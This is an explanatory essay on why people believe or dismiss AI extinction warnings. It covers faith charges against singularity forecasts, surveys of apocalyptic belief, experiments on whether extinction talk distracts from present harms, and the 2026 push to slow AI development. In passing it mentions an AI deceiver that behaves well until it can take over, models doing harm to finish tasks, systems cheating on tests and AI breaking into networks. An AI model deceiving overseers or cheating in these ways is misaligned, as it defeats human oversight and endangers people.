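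Bringsjord and his co-authors (2011) argued that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that it depends on faith instead of reason or evidence. The charge is fair for some of Kurzweil's claims. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, but nobody knows how to count years of progress, so it is hard to see what could prove him wrong. Vinge's prediction is much easier to test, because he gave a range of dates and said what would happen if he was wrong.

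Bostrom's caution about dates doesn't distinguish his argument from religious prophecy, since religious writers can be cautious too. Rick Warren, an evangelical pastor whom Cole-Turner also discusses, calls it "futile" to speculate about when Christ will return. Bostrom's argument differs because people can check parts of it in advance. METR has measured whether AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has tested whether its models will do harm to finish a task. But no test of behaviour can detect a perfect deceiver, which behaves well until it can take over.

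Sceptics have also made testable claims, and several no longer hold. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show that this is no longer true. To his credit, Newport makes clear what would change his mind. He compares planning for superintelligence to planning where to keep a Tyrannosaurus, and says he will worry about that once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs.

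Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could investigate it by experiment with 2016 technology. He had a point then, but researchers now run such experiments regularly. He was right that huge amounts of data would drive progress, though he gave too little credit to better algorithms. He also says that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a machine flawless values at the first attempt. This argument supports Bostrom, who worries about the same problem.

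**Do the dates move?** Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed. Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing look the most like religious ones. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it couldn't. In 2024 he said that by 2029 medical progress would give careful people back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. This is a different claim rather than a postponement of the old one, but the earlier failure seems to have done little to his confidence.

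A forecaster can get a date wrong without relying on faith. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice. He was wrong, and the successful weight-loss drugs that came later work mainly by reducing appetite. He made an ordinary mistake about how quickly a result in animals would lead to a treatment for people.

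Kurzweil has done better on AI itself. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Geraci found that nearly all its contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. It is too early to test either forecast, but after the progress of the past few years, Kurzweil's looks much better.

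Sceptics can also change the standard when a machine meets it. Kurzweil complains that they treat whatever computers still do badly as a permanent human strength. His example is Garry Kasparov, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later.

**Is doubt a moral fault?** Kurzweil thinks people doubt him because they expect change to continue at its present speed. He says it took him forty years to see "what was right in front of me". This is a little condescending, but he doesn't call doubters wicked, and he answers his critics in a long chapter. Roko's Basilisk comes much closer to making it a sin not to help create the AI, but Yudkowsky banned discussion of that idea.

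Cegłowski treats the belief itself as a moral fault. He asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?", and his answer includes grandiosity and megalomania. He also advises people to distrust arguments they can't refute, which would protect his own view from good arguments as well as bad ones. Lanier also thinks the belief is religious, but he says that many of the people who hold it are great and that he likes them.

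## Why do stories about the end of the world attract people?

Far more people have seen the *Terminator* films than have read *Superintelligence*. Researchers have proposed several reasons why stories about the end of the world can spread whether or not they are true. They have measured only a few of these, mostly for apocalyptic beliefs in general and seldom for beliefs about AI. People also have habits of mind that make them underrate catastrophes, so psychology alone isn't enough to judge whether the fear of superintelligence is too strong or too weak.

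### Charismatic threats

The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" to mean a quality that sets a person apart and leads others to treat them as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the word to dangers as well as people. Their main example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

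Conservationists describe some animals as charismatic. People care far more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think cancer has a similar charisma among diseases. It even has a best-selling "biography", *The Emperor of All Maladies*. A healthy person who never goes outside for fear of skin cancer is probably too worried about it, and may be overlooking many less dramatic causes of death.

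Agar and Vilaça explain how a charismatic threat becomes famous by drawing on the economist Robert Shiller, who argues that simple stories go viral and change what people do with their money. For example, the story that cryptocurrency is the future of money may keep people investing through one scandal after another. Agar and Vilaça think extinction stories spread in much the same way, with Hollywood's help. The *Terminator* films came up when Elon Musk warned the British prime minister Rishi Sunak about superintelligence in 2023.

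This matters because attention is limited. The psychologist Elke Weber describes a "finite pool of worry", which, unlike money, people can't save or borrow. If she is right, worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for everything else. Agar and Vilaça are most concerned about climate change, which people in rich countries notice mainly as bad weather and bumpy flights, while the poor suffer most of the harm.

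Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause for a change in how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else. *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects people and threatens to end humanity, made viewers wonder whether this could really happen, but gave them no evidence that it could. A scientific paper showing that a warmer climate had helped such a fungus to infect mice would be a good reason to worry more. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about AI, but they attribute part of the increase in worry since its release to extrinsic causes.

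They also grant that a superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent. They say that deciding how much worry it deserves would require working out how likely it is and how soon it might come, and they add, "We offer no such analysis here." That limit is fair, but it weakens their further claim that people tend to worry about superintelligence too much, because nobody can tell that a level of worry is too high without some idea of the right level.

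In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, climate change causes an abrupt ice age, a scenario that climate scientists do not take seriously. Yet the film may have brought public concern about the climate closer to what the evidence justified. A film about a murderous computer could do the same for concern about AI if people had been worrying too little.

The finite pool is also partly an assumption. In *Credible Threat* (2020), Ann Bostrom (not the philosopher Nick Bostrom), Böhm and colleagues noted that governments began cutting their budgets for climate change and other global risks as the economic costs of the coronavirus pandemic became clear. But that concerns money, and people who start to worry about one danger may become more alert to others. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, researchers tested the narrower question of whether warnings about extinction distract people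 from AI's present harms, Neuroscience News reports.

Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance", in which people from many cultures list ways humanity might end, rather than leaving the list to Hollywood. Insurers likewise have to list what might go wrong on a holiday, from lost luggage to kidnapping, before they can price a policy. Asking people from many cultures is a sensible way to find neglected dangers, though somebody would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

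### Who expects the end of the world?

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, tried to measure what people believe about the end of the world and what is associated with those beliefs. They developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. In mid-2025, they gave it to 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to fit a theory to the results.

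Nearly one in three of these Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime. But Matthew Billet, the lead author, explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others think of the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or the destruction of the planet.

Survey results also vary with the wording and the sample. Pew Research Center (2022) found that roughly 40 per cent of American adults thought the end times had already begun. In a survey of 1,600 people described in ChurchLeaders' *Most Don't Expect Doomsday Any Time Soon*, only 11 per cent agreed with the more specific claim that the world would end in their lifetime. The share expecting human extinction is probably smaller. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues,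 2026) cites an earlier study in which 3.1 per cent of participants expected it within a hundred years.

Billet and his colleagues were more interested in how these beliefs relate to people's reactions to danger. Each participant read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of the harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a tenth of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

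The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief. The table combines the results described in Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Dimension | What it asks | People who scored higher tended to |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | see global risks as more severe and support extreme action more |
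| Human causes | Will people bring it about? | see global risks as more severe |
| Divine causes | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | support extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much influence do I have over it? | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| Emotional value | Will it be a good thing in the end? | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

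According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action. People who expect God to end the world may see less point in trying to stop it. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in divine causes and people without a religion scored very low, but most participants in every group thought humans had a role.

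The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, because one might expect someone who welcomes the end to let it come. Religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies did not explain the result. The way the study measured support for action may partly explain it, because a person who likes the idea of upheaval might favour martial law or a revolution for reasons other than preventing a disaster.

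End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent in how much risk they would tolerate. This corresponds to an overall correlation of roughly 0.4, which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind. The findings held when Billet and colleagues controlled for political conservatism and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

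However, the study is correlational, so it can't show that the beliefs cause the reactions. Someone frightened by climate news may come to believe the end is near because of that fear. The study also provides little evidence about AI. The questionnaire covers the end of the world in general, and with five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have answered questions about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that the researchers tested the link between the beliefs and reactions to risk only in the United States.

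### Who fears AI?

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano report that most of the 402 Americans they surveyed in June 2023 disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's effect on society. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, adds that people with more social confidence and more experience of technology were more positive. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so public views may have changed.

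Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, defined as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. The average fear score was 3.38 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. More fearful people tended to view AI less favourably (a correlation of −0.30), but fear accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Women were more afraid than men on average, though a randomly chosen woman from the sample would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man only about 64 per cent of the time. More religious people tended to expect worse consequences (a correlation of 0.21), as did people who couldn't program (0.16).

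The study is small, and one of its results is odd. When the researchers controlled for people's general feelings about the singularity, greater fear was associated with more favourable attitudes to AI, the reverse of the simple correlation. The measures of fear and general feelings overlap so much that researchers probably can't separate their effects with a sample this small.

Other studies do not identify one type of person who fears AI. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* found that, among 253 Chinese medical students, the more neurotic had fewer negative attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.26), which seems to contradict the American result. But agreeable students, oddly, scored higher on both positive and negative attitudes. Some attitude questionnaires score their negative items in reverse, so that a high number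 means fewer objections. If this one did, the two studies would agree.

Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, surveyed 472 people in Serbia. Those with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to see ChatGPT as an existential threat. Men who valued obedience to authority, or who wanted some groups to rank above others, had more negative views of ChatGPT, while women with the same outlook had more positive ones.

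Findings on age and politics are no more consistent. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier surveys in which older people, conservatives and people with less formal education were more apprehensive about AI. Coelho and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of these traits and fear of the singularity, although with 159 participants they could easily have missed a weak one. Billet and colleagues found that end-of-world beliefs were generally weaker among older people, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

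Choosing to hear about the danger may predict how high a person thinks the risk is better than personality does. Before the Harvard event on AI and existential risk began, attendees gave far higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers had given in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the self-selected audience as one likely reason, along with changes to the question and AI's progress between the two surveys.

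### What people may get from such stories

An ending gives shape to the events before it. The literary scholar Paul Saint-Amour, cited by Tyler Austin Harper, a historian of extinction fears, thinks it is typically modern to see past disasters as leading to a still more devastating one. On that view, wars and plagues belong to a single story, and people alive today are living through its most important part. Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives could have a similar appeal, since it implies that what people do this century matters more than almost anything before it. This is a plausible explanation of the story's appeal, but none of these surveys measured whether people believe the story for that reason. Billet's questionnaire covers whether people expect the end to be good or bad, but not whether expecting it makes life more meaningful.

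Researchers have come closer to measuring the appeal of having a special role. Billet told DW that people who think their actions matter in the apocalypse, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. The survey partly supports him, since a sense of personal control and a positive view of the end were both associated with greater tolerance of risk. Critics often suspect that AI doomers enjoy knowing something their neighbours don't, but the survey did not test whether people enjoy this.

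The evidence that apocalyptic stories relieve uncertainty is less direct. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* describes research in which people who feel anxious and powerless are more likely to believe in a conspiracy, and the belief gives them some sense of security. *Suspicious of AI?* finds that people who see AI as more autonomous are more likely to believe in conspiracies about it. But expecting an accident with superintelligence is quite different from believing in a secret plot, and Bostrom's argument leaves a great deal uncertain.

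Fear of AI doesn't seem to bring much relief either. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* links fears about human survival to a low tolerance of uncertainty, a habit of expecting the worst, media stories and expert warnings. It describes the resulting fear as persistent and poorly defined. People who feel certain how the story of AI catastrophe ends may be more likely to find comfort in it.

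### A history of extinction panics

Harper (2024) calls certainty of catastrophe a "perverse comfort" in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, because people who are sure of catastrophe no longer have to do anything about it. He argues that fear of extinction is always present but rises into short, intense panics when science, technology and politics change quickly. The 1920s, after a world war and a deadly influenza pandemic, were one such period.

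In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. He wondered whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. The novelist H. G. Wells predicted that further wars would lead to extinction or to degradation beyond anyone's understanding. In 1925 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if people could ever use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing except divine intervention that could save them.

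Robots were part of this panic too. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers wipe out humanity. The play opened in Tokyo in 1923 and alarmed Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, so much that he set out to build kinder robots to prevent its story from coming true.

Harper describes such episodes as elite panics, which prominent people spread because they worry about losing their privileges as society changes. This is the least convincing part of his essay. He gives little evidence about their motives, and the people he names range from Churchill, who was moving to the right, to the socialists Wells and Haldane. Haldane had experienced bombing in the war, which gave him enough reason to think about more powerful bombs.

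In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, medieval historian Matthew Gabriele says that people of every social class have long expected the end of the world, though a medieval peasant usually worried more about the harvest. He thinks the idea that humans could destroy themselves is new and dates it to the nuclear arms race, but Churchill's essay shows that some people had the idea twenty years earlier. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse* traces both religious and secular expectations of the end to disasters, social dislocation and disappointed hopes, which fits Harper's account of the 1920s.

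None of this makes today's fears baseless, as Harper himself says. Some panics, such as the predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and 1970s, rested on bad science, but the nuclear scares of the Cold War had a real cause. The pessimists of the 1920s were wrong to expect people to destroy themselves soon, but right that far more powerful bombs were coming. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. So people who took the danger seriously may have helped reduce it.

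Harper worries more about certainty than fear, and Billet's survey suggests the difference matters. Americans who thought the end was near supported more action against global risks, so expecting the end soon does not usually make people give up. Support was lower among those who thought God controlled the end.

Harper notes that predictions that machines would replace human labour failed in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s. The machines of those decades could not write software or carry out parts of a research project, so those failures are weaker evidence about the machines of 2026. In *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, an interview with Illing, he complains that Silicon Valley thinks about AI through films such as *The Matrix*, but he accepts that AI has real risks.

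### Why people may underrate catastrophe

People usually judge danger from experience, emotion and imagination. News of a plane crash can make flying seem more dangerous than it is, while people can underestimate a danger that has never happened. Coleman and colleagues, who describe extinction as "unprecedented, abstract, vast, and extremely uncertain", ran five studies of how the public thinks about it.

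The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent, though the difference between the two samples was not statistically significant. Both estimates are high, since with eight billion people alive, even a 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths on average. Yet the typical American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction should become society's top priority, and the typical Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

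The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered how likely extinction had to be before they would put it first, from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave it hardly any more weight against other issues. In another experiment, with 568 participants, a short lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size didn't change priorities, though it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction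 from 12 to 5 per cent.

These results don't prove that people are biased, since someone may reasonably care more about people who are suffering now or doubt that governments would spend the money well. The surveys also concern extinction from any cause, not only AI. But if people's priorities stay the same when their estimates change, those priorities probably don't depend on those estimates. A lack of public alarm may therefore not be a sign that there is little danger.

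People may also avoid the subject because it reminds them of their own death. PsyPost describes five studies in which people who believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. Lifshin, one of the researchers, interprets the belief as psychological protection. If so, people who expect death to be final have more reason to avoid thinking about extinction, though accepting a scenario is different from judging it likely.

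Living through a disaster can make people less willing to think about the next one. Agar and Vilaça think that Covid-19 made pandemics "anti-charismatic", because people were so tired of lockdowns that they would rather discuss which weapons might stop a Terminator than think about another pandemic.

People also tend to underestimate fast growth because they extend recent change in a straight line, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year. A person who expects the same gain every year will predict 11 after ten years, but the correct figure is 1,024. If AI abilities grew like this, they could look manageable until shortly before they became unmanageable. The opposite mistake is to assume that a steep curve will continue, as forecasters did when they expected an infinite world population by 2026. To learn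 which mistake is more common in opinions about AI, psychologists would have to ask people to predict its progress and then compare the predictions with what happens.

### What an explanation of belief can show

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, which followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher.

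Researchers had been publishing such estimates for years, so most of this was not new evidence about AI. But it was new to readers, and learning that the builders of a technology think it might kill everyone is a reason to worry more. The post was also dramatic and easy to share. Agar and Vilaça usefully distinguish evidence from other influences, but a single message can contain both.

How much weight the researchers' estimates deserve depends on how they arrived at them. If a researcher's alarm came from films or friends, and would have been just as strong had no AI system ever broken into a real computer network, outsiders can't learn anything from it about those break-ins or what they mean. They can learn something if the alarm would have faded without such incidents. Estimates from a hundred researchers also deserve less weight if the researchers picked them up from one another than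 if they worked them out separately. Carlsmith had this kind of worry about his own friends and colleagues.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Someone who dismisses the danger because extinction is unpleasant to think about, or because nothing like it has happened before, may be right, but their confidence should not reassure anyone else.

Explaining why people believe something can change how much we trust them, but it can't refute an argument or measurement that others can check. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before would be just as accurate if everyone at METR had grown up on *Terminator* films. Most people can't check that estimate, though, so they have to decide whom to trust.

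## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms, and who gains from them?

Many critics of AI catastrophe predictions object mainly to their effects. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation, and that this benefits the companies responsible. Experiments suggest that extinction warnings don't make ordinary people care less about present harms. It is harder to tell whether the warnings have redirected research money or legislation. Some companies may well gain from the warnings, but other people gain from dismissing them, so who profits doesn't show whether the danger is real.

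### What would count as a distraction?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had made the same complaint before ChatGPT came out.

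Extinction warnings distract from present harms only if those harms get less public worry, press coverage, research money or lawmakers' time than they would have without the warnings. Evidence about one of these is a poor guide to the others. For example, voters might keep worrying about biased hiring software while their representatives spend a whole session on superintelligence.

The complaint also assumes that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. If people have a limited capacity for worry, as Elke Weber holds, the two should compete. But hearing that AI might kill everybody could also make someone more suspicious of the software that screens job applications.

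### What people thought after reading the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim, that extinction warnings make the public worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

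Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but concern about present harms stayed high. In the largest experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened.

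The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the results would be negative, and only one of the six is, a drop of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance, and only the first result, a rise of 0.18, was clearly significant. The final experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a slight rise in perceived impact. Its published figures imply a margin of error from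 about −0.2 to +0.4, so if extinction headlines do make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

The design leaves a lot untested. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real readers have seen such stories for years. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, but distraction matters most when people have to choose between risks. The researchers collected some rankings, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

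Participants were not setting research budgets or drafting laws either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but treats their effect on funding, expertise and regulators as an open question.

### Which warnings move people to act?

Some people who fear extinction have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 people fifteen sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most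 compelling and which was the least.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, who liked them more than most people did.

The method ranks messages, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than calling a senator's office. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

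Still, Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence from outside the survey. Despite years of prominent warnings, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This evidence is rough, but it covers a much longer period than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and it doesn't suggest that the public is too absorbed in extinction to notice anything else.

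Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This nearly reverses the complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms, since present harms would draw attention to extinction. The strategy makes sense only where the same rules address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Independent audits might do both, but an age limit for chatbots would not stop a machine from taking over.

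Events in 2026 also showed that a warning of extinction can reach politicians. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a new push for AI reform. A survey of short messages may not reliably predict what happens when an insider quits.

### Press coverage, money and law

Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarmist stories about AI often dealt with extinction. This shows that such stories are common, but not that they replace others. To test for replacement, researchers would have to check whether newspapers ran fewer stories about, say, biased algorithms in the weeks when extinction was in the news.

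Swoboda and colleagues examined the wider argument about institutions. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

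They are most convincing about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives also had influence in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and in industries such as tobacco they used it to play down risks. AI companies don't always seem keen to publicise danger, either. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to the risks of its technology.

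The evidence from legislation is more mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He objected partly because the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones, which is a kind of distraction argument. But he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk the following year, so the veto is now weaker evidence.

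Both sides have cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that it covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan, in his December 2025 essay, replies in effect that the order didn't do much about them, because it put its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Which view seems right depends on whether the order is judged by the topics it covered or by the legal force behind each one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which was a loss for people worried about either kind of harm.

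O'Sullivan's better example is the British government's decision to put staff and money into a taskforce set up to work mainly on extreme risks, which is now part of the AI Security Institute. However, the institute tests systems that people already use to see whether they cheat, so work that begins with extreme risks can also uncover present faults.

Müller and Spielkamp complain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that research on long-term risk receives "outsized resources". They are writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms. Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety. This is a lot for a young research field, but only about 1.3 per cent of what investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone.

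The figure also doesn't show that anyone diverted the money from work on present harms. A foundation that came out of effective altruism might otherwise have spent it on mosquito nets, not on audits of hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues add that groups working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. O'Sullivan's point about researchers is stronger. Young researchers tend to go where the grants and prestige are, and someone who spends a career on superintelligence can't spend those years studying workplace surveillance.

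Experts do not seem to have split into one camp worried about present harms and another worried about future catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each one. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. These risks are hard to assign to either camp. Disinformation, for instance, already does damage and could also make a society less able to deal with something worse.

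Müller and Spielkamp similarly describe how human rights violations could erode democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. They think the conflict comes from longtermist arithmetic, in which future lives outweigh everything else, but fear for people now alive doesn't depend on that arithmetic.

### Do the warnings serve those who give them?

O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He observes that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology. By warning of extinction, they make themselves seem indispensable, justify enormous investment and turn awkward questions about workers or pollution into abstract ones about controlling future machines. Each company can also defend its haste by saying a rival would be less careful.

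His main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode shows how weak a company's stated mission can be when billions of dollars depend on its chief executive. It is less useful as evidence about the warnings, because if executives who warn of disaster are seeking power and executives who dismiss the warnings are seeking profit, it is hard to imagine what they could do that would count against the theory.

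Müller and Spielkamp explain why a distant danger might suit a company. Its profits are safe as long as AI remains controllable, and nobody will care about them if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid questions about the harm its products do today. They also report that in 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Such placements are a real channel of influence, but unions and industry groups also try to place sympathetic people in government, and the placement doesn't show that the advice was bad.

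Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build general AI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people, they say, survive among those now trying to build general AI. In their view, these people use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Gebru and Torres call the outlook TESCREAL. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, the acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

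The name groups people who disagree about a great deal. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on the research that might bring it about. A claim's ancestry is also weak evidence against it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, yet researchers who study racial bias in algorithms still use correlations. The history is more useful as a reason to check whether old prejudices have affected whose lives forecasters count.

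Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. They argue that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can write a safety protocol for a machine that is meant to do everything. Their position is surprisingly close to that of MIRI, whose researchers also think nobody should build a general superintelligence at present.

Many people who give these warnings don't stand to profit from an AI company. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside AI executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year, he said, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. Academics can have other interests, such as grants and fame, but corporate strategy doesn't explain why people outside the companies give the warnings.

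### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The argument about motives became much more practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI development. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general idea.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release, and wants a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

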